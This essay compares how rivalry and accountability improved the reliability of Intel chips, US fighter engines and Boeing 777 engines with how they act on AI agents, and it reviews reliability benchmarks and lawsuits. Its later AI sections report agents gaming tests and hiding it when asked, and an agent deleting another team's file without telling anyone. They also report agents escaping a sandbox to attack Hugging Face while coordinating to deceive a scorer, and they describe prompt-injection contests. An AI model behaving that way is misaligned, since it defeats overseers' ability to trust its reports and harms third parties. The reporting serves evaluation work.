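Testing chips on delivery finds only the faults that appear during the tests. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's new Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. The flaw was in the design, so every chip had it and passed inspection. Intel calculated that a typical user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the Pentium but was also developing a competing processor, estimated that a heavy spreadsheet user would encounter one every 24 days.

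The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000, almost entirely because they assume different things about which numbers people divide and how often. How often a rare fault appears depends as much on how the product is used as on the product itself. IBM stopped shipping its Pentium computers, and within days Intel offered to replace any customer's chip. Intel took a charge of $475 million, according to its 1994 annual report. In this case market pressure did make a company pay for a rare fault, but only after one unusually careful user had found it and the press had reported it.

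Three decades later, Intel's desktop processors had a problem that developed over time. The company launched its 13th generation in October 2022 and a few months later sold a version that was the first to reach 6 gigahertz without user adjustment. Some owners' computers began to crash, often with a misleading message that the graphics card had run out of memory. In July 2024 Intel announced that its own control code had caused the processors to receive too much voltage. In September it traced the damage to a circuit that aged too quickly under high voltage and heat. A software update could protect healthy chips but not repair worn ones, so Intel extended the warranty by two years.

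Intel took 21 months from the launch to announce a cause, although it had sold millions of the chips. Most buyers owned one processor each and could not tell whether the chip or a game was at fault. Buyers who kept records could do better. Puget Systems, an American workstation builder that sets cautious power limits on its machines, counted the failures among its own sales and found that Intel's 13th and 14th generations failed less often than the 11th. Its records show how much the failure rate depended on settings, and that a careful buyer with thousands of machines could still miss much of a problem that gamers encountered daily.

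Intel was competing closely with AMD on speed, and pushing a chip to 6 gigahertz leaves less margin for error. That makes premise 3 plausible here, but no public evidence shows that Intel shortened its tests to reach that speed first. AMD gained desktop sales in 2024, as the reputation models predict, but its gaming processors were also faster than Intel's that year, so the crashes may explain only part of the gain.

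## Jet engines and the second supplier

In the 1970s the US Air Force could count engine failures as carefully as Hewlett-Packard counted faulty memory chips, but it had only one supplier for its newest fighter engine. It paid a second company to develop an alternative, mainly to get a more dependable engine.

### An engine built for thrust

In February 1970 Pratt & Whitney beat General Electric (GE) to the contract for the F100, which would power the F-15 fighter and later the F-16. The Air Force wanted the engine to produce twice as much thrust per pound as earlier fighter engines, and it wanted the F-15 in service by November 1974 because it feared new Soviet aircraft. Pratt met both goals. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, a RAND study by Camm, reports that Pratt's engineers warned early on that the engine would be expensive to maintain, but Air Force officials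 told them not to worry about that yet.

The F100 had two serious faults in service. The first was stall-stagnation, in which the airflow through the engine broke down and did not recover, so the pilot had to shut the engine down and restart it in flight. By early 1979, F-15 pilots had made 50 landings on one engine because of it. The fault was more dangerous in the new F-16, which had only one engine.

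The second fault was that parts wore out quickly. Each time a pilot moves the throttle from idle to full power and back, the engine's hottest parts expand and contract, and eventually they crack. *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (Drewes, 1987) reports that the design allowed for 1,765 of these cycles in 3,000 hours of use. By late 1979 the Air Force expected 10,360 in 2,000 hours, nearly nine times as many per hour. The F100 was so powerful that pilots had invented new combat manoeuvres, which required constant throttle changes.

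Competition between Pratt and GE had already produced an engine, the F100, that met its thrust target but broke down in use. The Air Force had not required the F100 to survive a set number of cycles. Four months later, it gave GE the contract for the B-1 bomber's engine and required durability, because by then it had seen the damage that cycles could do.

The F100's development was hurried, mostly by the customer. The general in charge waived part of a 150-hour endurance test to protect the F-15's schedule. Drewes concludes that the waiver neither caused the later faults nor delayed their discovery.

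### Who would pay for the repairs

Pratt argued that the engine met its specification, so the Air Force should pay for any changes. Air Force officers complained that Pratt sent lawyers to meetings they had expected to be about engineering. They once arranged to meet Pratt's engineers at an Atlanta airport hotel without telling the company's senior managers.

Pratt also had a financial reason not to make parts last longer. It sold the Defense Department more than $660 million of spare parts in 1982 alone. Air Force officials told Camm that spare-parts sales gave both engine makers strong incentives to resist better durability, and that competition alone could not overcome those incentives.

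GE wanted to get back into the fighter business. In 1975 it used its own money to build a demonstration engine, largely from parts of its bomber engine. The bomber engine's core was designed to last for many cycles, and GE added a control system that effectively eliminated stall-stagnations. In February 1979 the Air Force gave GE a $79.7 million contract to develop the design further. Few officials expected to buy the engine in large numbers. They mainly wanted a credible threat to use against Pratt. Pratt lobbied Congress to cut the funding, which hardened the Air Force's support for GE.

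### Contracts that rewarded durability

In May 1983 the Air Force asked both companies to bid for about 2,000 engines over six years. Each had to quote prices for supplying all of them, three-quarters, half or a quarter, and the Air Force could change the shares every year. It ranked ease of support and the cost of ownership over 20 years among its main criteria. Under the proposed warranty, the maker would take on much of the cost of failures:

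- For three years or 1,000 flight hours, it had to put right defects in materials and workmanship.
- For eight years or 3,000 cycles, it had to cover failures in the hottest parts of the engine. It also had to repair any engine that lost more than 2% of its thrust or used over 5% more fuel than specified.
- Later, it would pay $25,000 for each engine removal above the rate it had promised, and receive the same amount for each one below.

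The target for the hottest parts was 4,000 cycles, longer than the warranty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2000 Is (Nearly) Now* (1987) put that at about 2,000 flight hours, or eight to ten years in a fighter before a major inspection.

In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt. Pratt had tried to win the whole order by charging much more, especially for its warranty, if the Air Force bought even one engine from GE. Congress refused to pay the high warranty price, and in later rounds Pratt's price came close to GE's. Pratt's share of yearly orders rose from a quarter in the first year to 64% in 1990. Over the six years GE sold 795 engines and Pratt 769.

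The yearly contests also kept GE under pressure. Air Force officials found GE less responsive after its early success, much as they had found Pratt when it was the only supplier. But both companies knew that the Air Force would never drop either completely, because it wanted to keep the competition going.

### The new engines compared

Pratt's improved engine was the F100-PW-220, and GE's was the F110. Camm compares them with an early version of the F100.

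| Measure | Early F100 | F100-PW-220 | F110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall-stagnations per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2 to 1 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 |
| Pump failures per 100,000 flight hours | 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.6 to 4.4 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| Maintenance hours per flight hour | 8.5 | 4.0 to 4.6 | 3.3 to 4.3 |
| Life of the hottest parts, in cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

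On these figures, both new engines needed about half as many removals and half as much maintenance as the early F100, and their hottest parts lasted more than twice as long. But the figures date from 1986, when the first squadrons received the engines, so the numbers for the new engines must come mostly from tests and forecasts.

The F110's rate of zero stall-stagnations is the least certain figure. By the rule of three, GE would have needed 60,000 flight hours without one to rule out a rate above 0.05 per 1,000 hours. According to Drewes, the Air Force had also tried to make the F110 stall and failed, which gave it better evidence than the flight hours alone.

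### What the rivalry added

Some of the improvement came before the Air Force funded GE. The F100's stall rate fell from 9 per 1,000 engine hours in early 1976 to 4.1 at the end of 1977, mainly because of changes to the afterburner, which burns extra fuel behind the turbine. These figures may count stalls that cleared on their own, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table. In 1979 technicians began using a fibre-optic viewer to inspect turbines without taking the engine apart. In one urgent check of 557 engines they rejected 23%, and turbine failures then fell sharply.

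Pratt's new engine also grew out of repairs the company was already making. It combined a longer-lasting core, a digital control system, a better fuel pump and an engine-monitoring system. The Air Force paid Pratt to develop all of these and fitted several to older F100s. The time between major overhauls rose from 1,250 cycles in 1979 to 4,000 in the new engine.

The Air Force had changed its own methods too. In 1977 it set up a permanent office for engine development, whose staff carried experience from one engine to the next. The office tested engines with throttle movements like those of real missions and required makers to work out how each critical part would fail. Neither company wanted to apply those methods intensively, and Camm concludes that competition alone would probably not have made them do so.

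The Air Force brought in GE because the F100 was failing, and it was trying other fixes at the same time. Camm found nobody with detailed or quantitative evidence of what the competition alone had achieved. Participants told him they would have designed much the same engines without the warranties. Camm doubts this, because a company that expects to pay for failures has a reason to design against them, but he could not disprove it.

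Competition most clearly changed Pratt's behaviour. Air Force generals had once thought Pratt had agreed to share the cost of the digital control, but the company backed out. In December 1982, with a contest approaching, Pratt offered fixed prices and guarantees that it had refused in 1977 and 1978. Camm's interviewees reported that both companies agreed to many contract changes at no extra charge. Competition probably brought the repairs into production sooner and on better terms. It also gave the Air Force a second engine that had solved the stall problem in a different way.

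The second engine cost the Air Force about $330 million to develop, while Pratt's improved engine cost $227 million. A completely new design would have cost about $1.5 billion. The price was low because GE reused much of its bomber engine, and it fell further when President Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981, since the two engines could share tools, parts and repair shops.

Nobody has established how much the competition saved. The Air Force estimated the savings at $3 billion over 20 years. Pratt had claimed that accepting its offer without a competition would save about the same amount.

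GE's reuse of its bomber engine also reduced the effect of the split in experience that premise 2 describes. The F110's core had already been tested for years, and GE was using a closely related core in an engine for airliners and Air Force tankers. The Air Force flew some early F110s harder than the rest so that faults would appear before most of the fleet had seen as much use.

### Three engines for the Boeing 777

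Airlines had a similar choice in the 1990s, when Pratt, GE and Rolls-Royce all offered engines for the Boeing 777. The 777 had two engines, and regulators limited how far twin-engine aircraft could fly from an airport in case one engine failed. To fly routes up to 180 minutes from an airport, an airline needed an engine type that shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 engine hours. Manufacturers normally had to demonstrate that rate in airline service first, but Boeing wanted approval from the first day of service.

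Boeing would have needed 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown to prove that rate from the operating record alone. Instead, it flew about a thousand test flights with each engine type, which gave only several thousand engine hours. Regulators therefore had to rely partly on analysis of earlier engines and on whether Boeing had fixed the known causes of shutdowns.

The Pratt version met the requirement at entry into service. American regulators approved it for 180 minutes on 30 May 1995, a week before United Airlines began flying it. The GE version entered service in November 1995 and the Rolls-Royce version in spring 1996, but neither seems to have received the same approval until the autumn of 1996. Pratt and Rolls-Royce had developed their engines from existing designs, whereas GE's was largely new. In 1997 British Airways temporarily took its GE-powered 777s off transatlantic routes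 because of worn gearbox bearings.

Pratt was therefore first to market and first to prove its engine reliable, which is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts. The approval rule explains much of this, since an airline could not use the aircraft fully without approval. We cannot tell from this case whether three makers reached the standard sooner than one would have, because there was no comparable 777 with a single engine supplier. Pratt's early lead did not last. In 1999 Boeing chose GE as the only engine supplier for its longer-range 777s, which needed more thrust.

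### Why later contests turned out differently

The Air Force was in an unusually strong position in the 1980s. It dominated the market for these engines, set the terms and logged every removal and repair. It placed new orders each year, so a company with a poor record could soon lose sales. GE already had a working engine when the Air Force offered it money, so Pratt had to take the threat seriously.

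The contest for the F-22's engine had some of those conditions but not the yearly orders. Pratt offered lower-risk technology and stressed reliability, while GE offered a more novel engine with better performance. The Air Force chose Pratt in 1991, apparently because it worried about the risk of GE's design, according to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025), an article in the Defense Acquisition Research Journal. After its bad experience with the F100, the Air Force rewarded reliability, but it then had only one engine supplier for the F-22.

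Congress tried to repeat the earlier arrangement for the F-35. From the mid-1990s it made the Pentagon fund a second engine alongside Pratt's F135, the F136, which GE developed and Rolls-Royce later joined. The Pentagon proposed ending the F136 in 2007, arguing that the F135 was going well and that competition would not save enough to cover the cost of development. Congress kept funding the F136 until 2011, then agreed to stop, and the engine never went into production.

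*Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*, by Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, notes that the government had to pay for a second development programme and that each maker would learn more slowly how to build its engine cheaply, because orders would be divided between two production lines. Pentagon cost analysts were also sceptical of the savings, but they thought a second engine could be useful if the F-35 later needed more thrust, because the F135 was already running close to its temperature limits.

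The F-35 case also differed from the F100's in that the engine had no long record of failures to make the customer desperate for an alternative. For *The Next Great Engine War* (2005), Amick interviewed veterans of the 1980s contest. He recommended yearly competitions for the F-35, with support costs among the criteria, and advised against relying on warranties, although many of Camm's interviewees had considered them the key to the first contest's success.

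The next attempt was a programme to develop adaptive engines, which change their airflow in flight to save fuel or add thrust. In 2016 the Air Force gave GE and Pratt contracts worth $1.01 billion each to build and test prototypes sized for the F-35. The targets were at least 25% more range and 10% more thrust. Unlike in the F110 contest, reliability was not the main aim.

The Air Force also chose not to make the engines fit the F-35 version that lands vertically, whose needs had compromised the existing engine for the other versions. That left fewer possible customers, and no aircraft programme had committed to buying either engine. A Senate committee complained that more than $4 billion of work might go to waste. In 2023 the Air Force decided to upgrade the F-35's existing Pratt engine instead.

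Neither company had orders to win, so reliability could not affect its sales. The programme paid mainly for design and did little to develop manufacturing or maintenance, so it produced prototypes without the service records that had let the Air Force compare the F110 with Pratt's engine. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* attributes the weaker results after the 1980s largely to winner-take-all contests. GE and Pratt later competed to power the Air Force's next fighter, as AIN's *With the Adaptive-cycle Engine, 'The Great Engine War' in the U.S. Resumes* (2023) reported. Their rivalry could again improve reliability if the Air Force buys from both and bases each company's share on its engines' service records.

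## AI models and the gap between capability and reliability

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies compete to build the most capable AI models, and the models' test scores have risen quickly. Most tests measure the share of tasks a model gets right in one attempt at each. A business that wants to hand a task to an AI agent also needs to know whether the agent will succeed on repeated attempts, or when a customer words the same request differently.

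### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Its chance of succeeding every time, called pass^k, is *p*^*k*. At 80% per attempt and five attempts, pass@k is 99.97% and pass^k is 33%. A company filming a demonstration needs only one good run, but a customer who relies on the agent every day needs every run to succeed.

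| Success per try | At least one success in 5 tries | Success in all 5 tries | Success in all 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% | almost never |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 99% | almost always | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | almost always | 99.5% | 90% |

An agent with an average success rate of 80% may fail at random, or it may always solve four-fifths of its tasks and always fail the rest. Only in the second case can its owner learn which tasks not to give it.

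Real agents fall somewhere in between. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, Toloka, which sells data to AI developers, ran 18 models five times on routine business tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 52% of the tasks in all five runs and about 60% by the most generous count. If it had failed at random on 40% of attempts, it would have solved only 8% of the tasks in all five runs, so it probably failed mostly on the same tasks each time.

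### Twelve measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of the question. The researchers, at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the other 26.

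They ran each task five times under identical conditions. Then they reworded the instructions in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and abbreviations. They also made a fifth of the calls to software tools go wrong and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another AI model checked the logs for broken rules and graded how serious each violation was.

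| Quality | Measure | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | All five runs of a task end the same way |
| | Mix of actions | Each run uses the same kinds of action |
| | Order of actions | Each run takes its actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Cost and time vary little between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats change |
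| | Wording | Accuracy holds up when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | The agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% |
| | Discrimination | The agent is more confident on tasks it solves than on tasks it fails |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result is small |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent breaks no rules |
| | Severity | Any violations do little harm |

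The outcome consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, the score is 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

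Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan use "reliability" to mean something different from a low failure rate. An agent that fails a task every time gets full marks for outcome consistency. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier draft, they explain that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails and reliability concerns what its failures are like. Deployment needs both, since a customer can work around predictable failures only if there are few enough of them.

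### A large rise and a small one

Accuracy rose steeply over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, the software company causaLens' summary of the earlier draft, reports yearly gains on GAIA of about 21 percentage points in accuracy and 0.03 in reliability, which is scored from 0 to 1.

Reliability gains were uneven. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their overall success rate more accurately, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models already handled failing tools well, but rewording the instructions still lowered many models' accuracy. Consistency improved little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to attempt a task.

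On the GAIA benchmark, the newest models were no better than older ones, and sometimes worse, at identifying which of their answers were wrong. An agent may correctly estimate that 70% of its answers are right, but if it cannot identify the wrong ones, it cannot tell users which answers to check.

Princeton's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* still listed the same 15 models in late November 2026, with no results for the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. Averaged over both benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, the models' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and their reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Accuracy and reliability are only loosely linked on GAIA. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one model that answers 25.7% of the questions correctly scores 0.82 for reliability, while GPT-5.5 answers 62.8% correctly but scores 0.79 because its results vary more between runs. GPT-5.5 does better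 on τ-bench, with 79.5% accuracy and 0.89 reliability, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

The contrast between the two trends depends partly on the scale. Even the least reliable model on the tracker scores 0.69 for reliability, so reliability had much less room to rise than accuracy did. That model is 0.31 short of a perfect score and the most reliable model is 0.13 short, a reduction of 58%. Between the same two models, the share of tasks failed falls by 70%, from 83% to 25%. Reliability still lags on this comparison, but by much less than the yearly gains suggest.

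The main finding held after the researchers corrected two problems with their measurements. Readers of the first draft noticed that its formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. The researchers fixed the formula, and outcome consistency now ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. They also discovered that agents could sometimes find GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer or on websites that hosted a copy, and blocked access to them.

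The three companies' models have similar scores. Anthropic's were better at estimating their own success rates, but on τ-bench only two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, expressed confidence that helped predict whether an answer was right. Rabanser and colleagues call the overall pattern an industry-wide plateau. Hewlett-Packard's memory suppliers, by contrast, differed widely. When no AI company stands out on reliability, customers can do little to reward one for it, which helps explain why premise 4 might hold here even for buyers who test carefully.

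### Longer tasks at two levels of success

Another way to compare capability with reliability is to fix a success rate and measure how long a task a model can complete at that rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve to each model's results to predict its chance of success at each length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance.

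By METR's estimates, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 4 minutes and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had horizons of 14.5 hours and 63 minutes. In three years, the 50% horizon grew about 200-fold and the 80% horizon about 100-fold. This is strong evidence that AI companies have improved more than their demonstrations, because the tasks that a model completes four times out of five have also become far longer.

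But the ratio between the two horizons has grown from about 6 to 1 for GPT-4 to 14 to 1 for Opus 4.6. One reader in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, found this odd because the two had historically moved together.

Even 80% is far below what routine use without supervision requires. METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so any two horizons determine the rest:

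horizon at success rate *q* = *h*₅₀ × (*h*₈₀/*h*₅₀)^(ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) / ln 4)

For Opus 4.6 this puts the 99% horizon at about nine seconds. The figure shows how quickly manageable tasks get shorter as the required success rate rises, when success declines as gradually with task length as it does for this model. It is not a forecast, because few real tasks are so short and the curve may have the wrong shape far from the middle.

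The comparison is also becoming harder to make. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, but according to the *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the stronger models had nearly exhausted that set too.

### From passing tests to a change worth merging

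Coding benchmark scores can overstate a model's usefulness. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real problems in open-source software, and automatic tests grade each fix. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of such projects to judge fixes that had passed. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not treat this result as a fixed limit on the agents' ability, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to comments as a human programmer would.

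According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. The first problem can raise scores, and the second can lower them.

The AI company Cognition designed a stricter test, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present in *Introducing FrontierCode*. It measures whether a maintainer would accept a code change into the project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the graders combine hidden tests with a checklist that maintainers wrote, covering matters such as style, the project's conventions and whether the change breaks something else. When Cognition launched the test in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026).

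Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% on it when announcing Claude Fable 5.2 in November. FrontierCode 2.0 has different tasks from the earlier version, so comparing scores on the two doesn't give a rate of improvement. Still, the best model now available produces a change that meets the standard on only about half the tasks. The test also gives AI companies a headline score that rewards some of the qualities maintainers look for, which older tests ignored.

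### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

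Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

Cheating rates differ widely within companies as well as between them. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5, and Google's models span almost the whole range. The samples are small. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its tie with Fable 5.2 is weak evidence about which is better, but sampling error of this size could not explain the gap between 4% and 60%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

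Cheating also makes other test scores less trustworthy. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on cybersecurity exercises. Their average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when he excluded passes that involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Explicit warnings reduced the cheating but did not end it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks and caught all five cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked.

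The behaviour has also extended beyond test environments. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a thousand of the agents had been exchanging messages about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### Attacks that need to work only once

Customers also need a model to follow its rules when someone is trying to make it break them. A jailbreak is a message written to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read while working for someone else.

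Gray Swan pays members of the public to try such attacks. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An attacker needs only one success, so pass@k is the relevant measure. At 2.8% per try, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within 25 independent tries. However, a skilled minority of 1,179 participants accounted for all the successes.

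These contests do not yet establish a trend. Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarises one from March 2026 in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 prompt injections against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. The November contest used different models and attacks, so comparing the two would not separate changes in the models from changes in the test.

The rankings also depend on the kind of failure. Google's newest models cheat more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but they were among the best at resisting prompt injection. At least one of 15 injection attempts succeeded against Nemotron in 94.3% of cases. Customers have to decide which failures matter most, and a company can truthfully advertise whichever test it does best on.

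### Why reliability might lag

One possible explanation is that competition rewards the headline score, as the race models would suggest. AI companies can earn a great deal from models that need supervision. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their errors because a person checks the output before it takes effect. Such an assistant resembles a self-driving car with a safety driver. If most customers are willing to supervise, a developer gains more from enabling a model to attempt harder work than from removing its last few errors.

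The Gray Swan results are some evidence against a strong version of this explanation. Cheating raises a model's test scores, so a company that cared only about those scores would have little reason to stop it. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, which are close competitors, have the models that cheat least. They may have worked to reduce cheating because paying customers notice when an agent fakes its work, or because they rely on the same agents for their own research.

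Another explanation is that reliability is harder to improve than capability. The Princeton researchers expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as difficult as the last, much as each tenfold cut in the failure rate on a Duane curve requires the same multiple of exposure. They think an agent working alone where mistakes are costly needs to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before its remaining failures stop mattering, and they doubt that current methods will reach that level. Some larger models are less consistent, which fits this explanation because it suggests that the usual way of improving a model can make it less reliable.

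The researchers also list reasons they could be wrong. They used judgement in choosing their measures, and accuracy might become so high that the other measures no longer matter. Reliability could also be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their first draft continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years, although the researchers do not believe it will continue that way.

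Reliability may also lag because few people have measured it. Running every task five times, rewording it and making its tools fail costs many times as much as a single run, and nobody had combined these measures in one score before. Gray Swan's public ranking could prompt improvements, as Hewlett-Packard's comparison did among American chipmakers. If the companies near the bottom improve sharply over their next few releases, lack of measurement was probably a large part of the problem. Slow improvement despite the publicity would suggest that reliability is hard to improve or that customers do not care about it.

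None of this evidence isolates the effect of competition, because no study varies the number of competitors. Every model in the Princeton data came from one of three companies competing at the same time, and no company has developed comparable models without rivals. The three companies also used similar methods and ever more computing power, so competition, methods or computing power could explain why their results are alike. A monopolist might have released models later and made them more reliable, or might have had less reason to improve them.

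A more promising comparison would hold the models constant and vary the customers. The same model may answer questions for a bank that logs every error and for individuals who rarely check its answers. If developers fix the failures reported by the bank sooner than those encountered by individuals, buyers' ability to measure reliability probably helps speed up the fixes, as it did for chips and fighter engines.

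## Who pays for removing rare AI failures

Competing makers of chips, fighter engines and airliners improved reliability most clearly when customers or regulators held them accountable for failures. Hewlett-Packard could count faulty chips and buy from another supplier, the Air Force used its contracts to penalize engine failures, and regulators kept unproven airliners out of service. Aircraft makers also learned from one another's accidents. AI developers face each of these pressures only partly.

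### Buyers who can test

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once cannot tell how often the chatbot is wrong or whether other people get the same answer. Ten journalists asked New York City's official chatbot the same question and got different, incorrect answers, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

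A business can test an agent by running it repeatedly on its own tasks. By the rule of three, it would need between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure to confirm the reliability that the Princeton researchers want from agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences. The computing may be cheap, but somebody has to grade the results. The business also has to repeat the test after each update, since a newer model can be less reliable than the one it replaces.

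How much a business will pay for reliability depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of having a person check the work. Suppose each mistake costs $2,000, and a person can check each task for $3 and catch every error. If an unsupervised agent fails on 1% of tasks, its mistakes would cost an average of $20 a task, so the business pays for the checker. At a failure rate of 0.2%, mistakes would still cost $4 a task, so the business keeps the checker and gains nothing from the improvement. It saves money by letting the agent work alone only if the failure rate is below 0.15%, and it can never save more than the $3 a task it paid for checking.

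If a mistake costs only $2, the business doesn't need a person to check the agent's work, and cutting failures from 1% to 0.1% saves it less than two cents a task. Developers therefore earn little from reliability when errors are cheap, or when errors are expensive but a person can catch them. They earn more when an agent is good enough to replace that person.

The Princeton researchers suspect that reliability has improved unevenly because companies have trained their models for some qualities but not yet for consistency. Businesses might change that by refusing to buy inconsistent agents.

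The best objection is that buyers test for failures that would harm them. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not the customer for their work. A bank that tested an agent on its own accounts would not discover a tendency to break into other companies' computers, and it would have little reason to pay for removing it.

### Courts and the cost of harm

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm that its customers did not notice or did not suffer. On 14 October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Florida had sued in June. Texas followed in late October (Law360, *Texas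 Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*) and California in November, bringing the total to at least eleven states.

The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of their demands would also restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, Florida's ten claims include strict liability for a defective design. Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that its testing was normal for the industry.

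OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and the alleged incidents may all predate it. No court has yet decided any of these state cases, so their effect so far comes from the threat they pose. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in May that some chatbot companies were already changing their practices to prepare for investigations.

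In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to its social networks. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt the same safety measures, and OpenAI is also asking for rules that cover the whole industry. A company that has to pay for safety has a reason to want its rivals to pay too, so a suit against one company can raise standards at others.

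But courts are slow. Most states sued Meta in 2023, after teenagers had been using its products for years. Courts also often hold the company that used the AI liable rather than the one that built it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The award was only about C$800, but the ruling gave companies with AI customer-service agents a reason to ask their suppliers how often the agents are wrong.

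Suits like these work best against failures that happen often enough for victims to come forward. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen a thousand times a day on a service that handles a billion conversations a day. But a failure that might happen once in twenty years, and might be catastrophic, would have no plaintiffs until after it happened.

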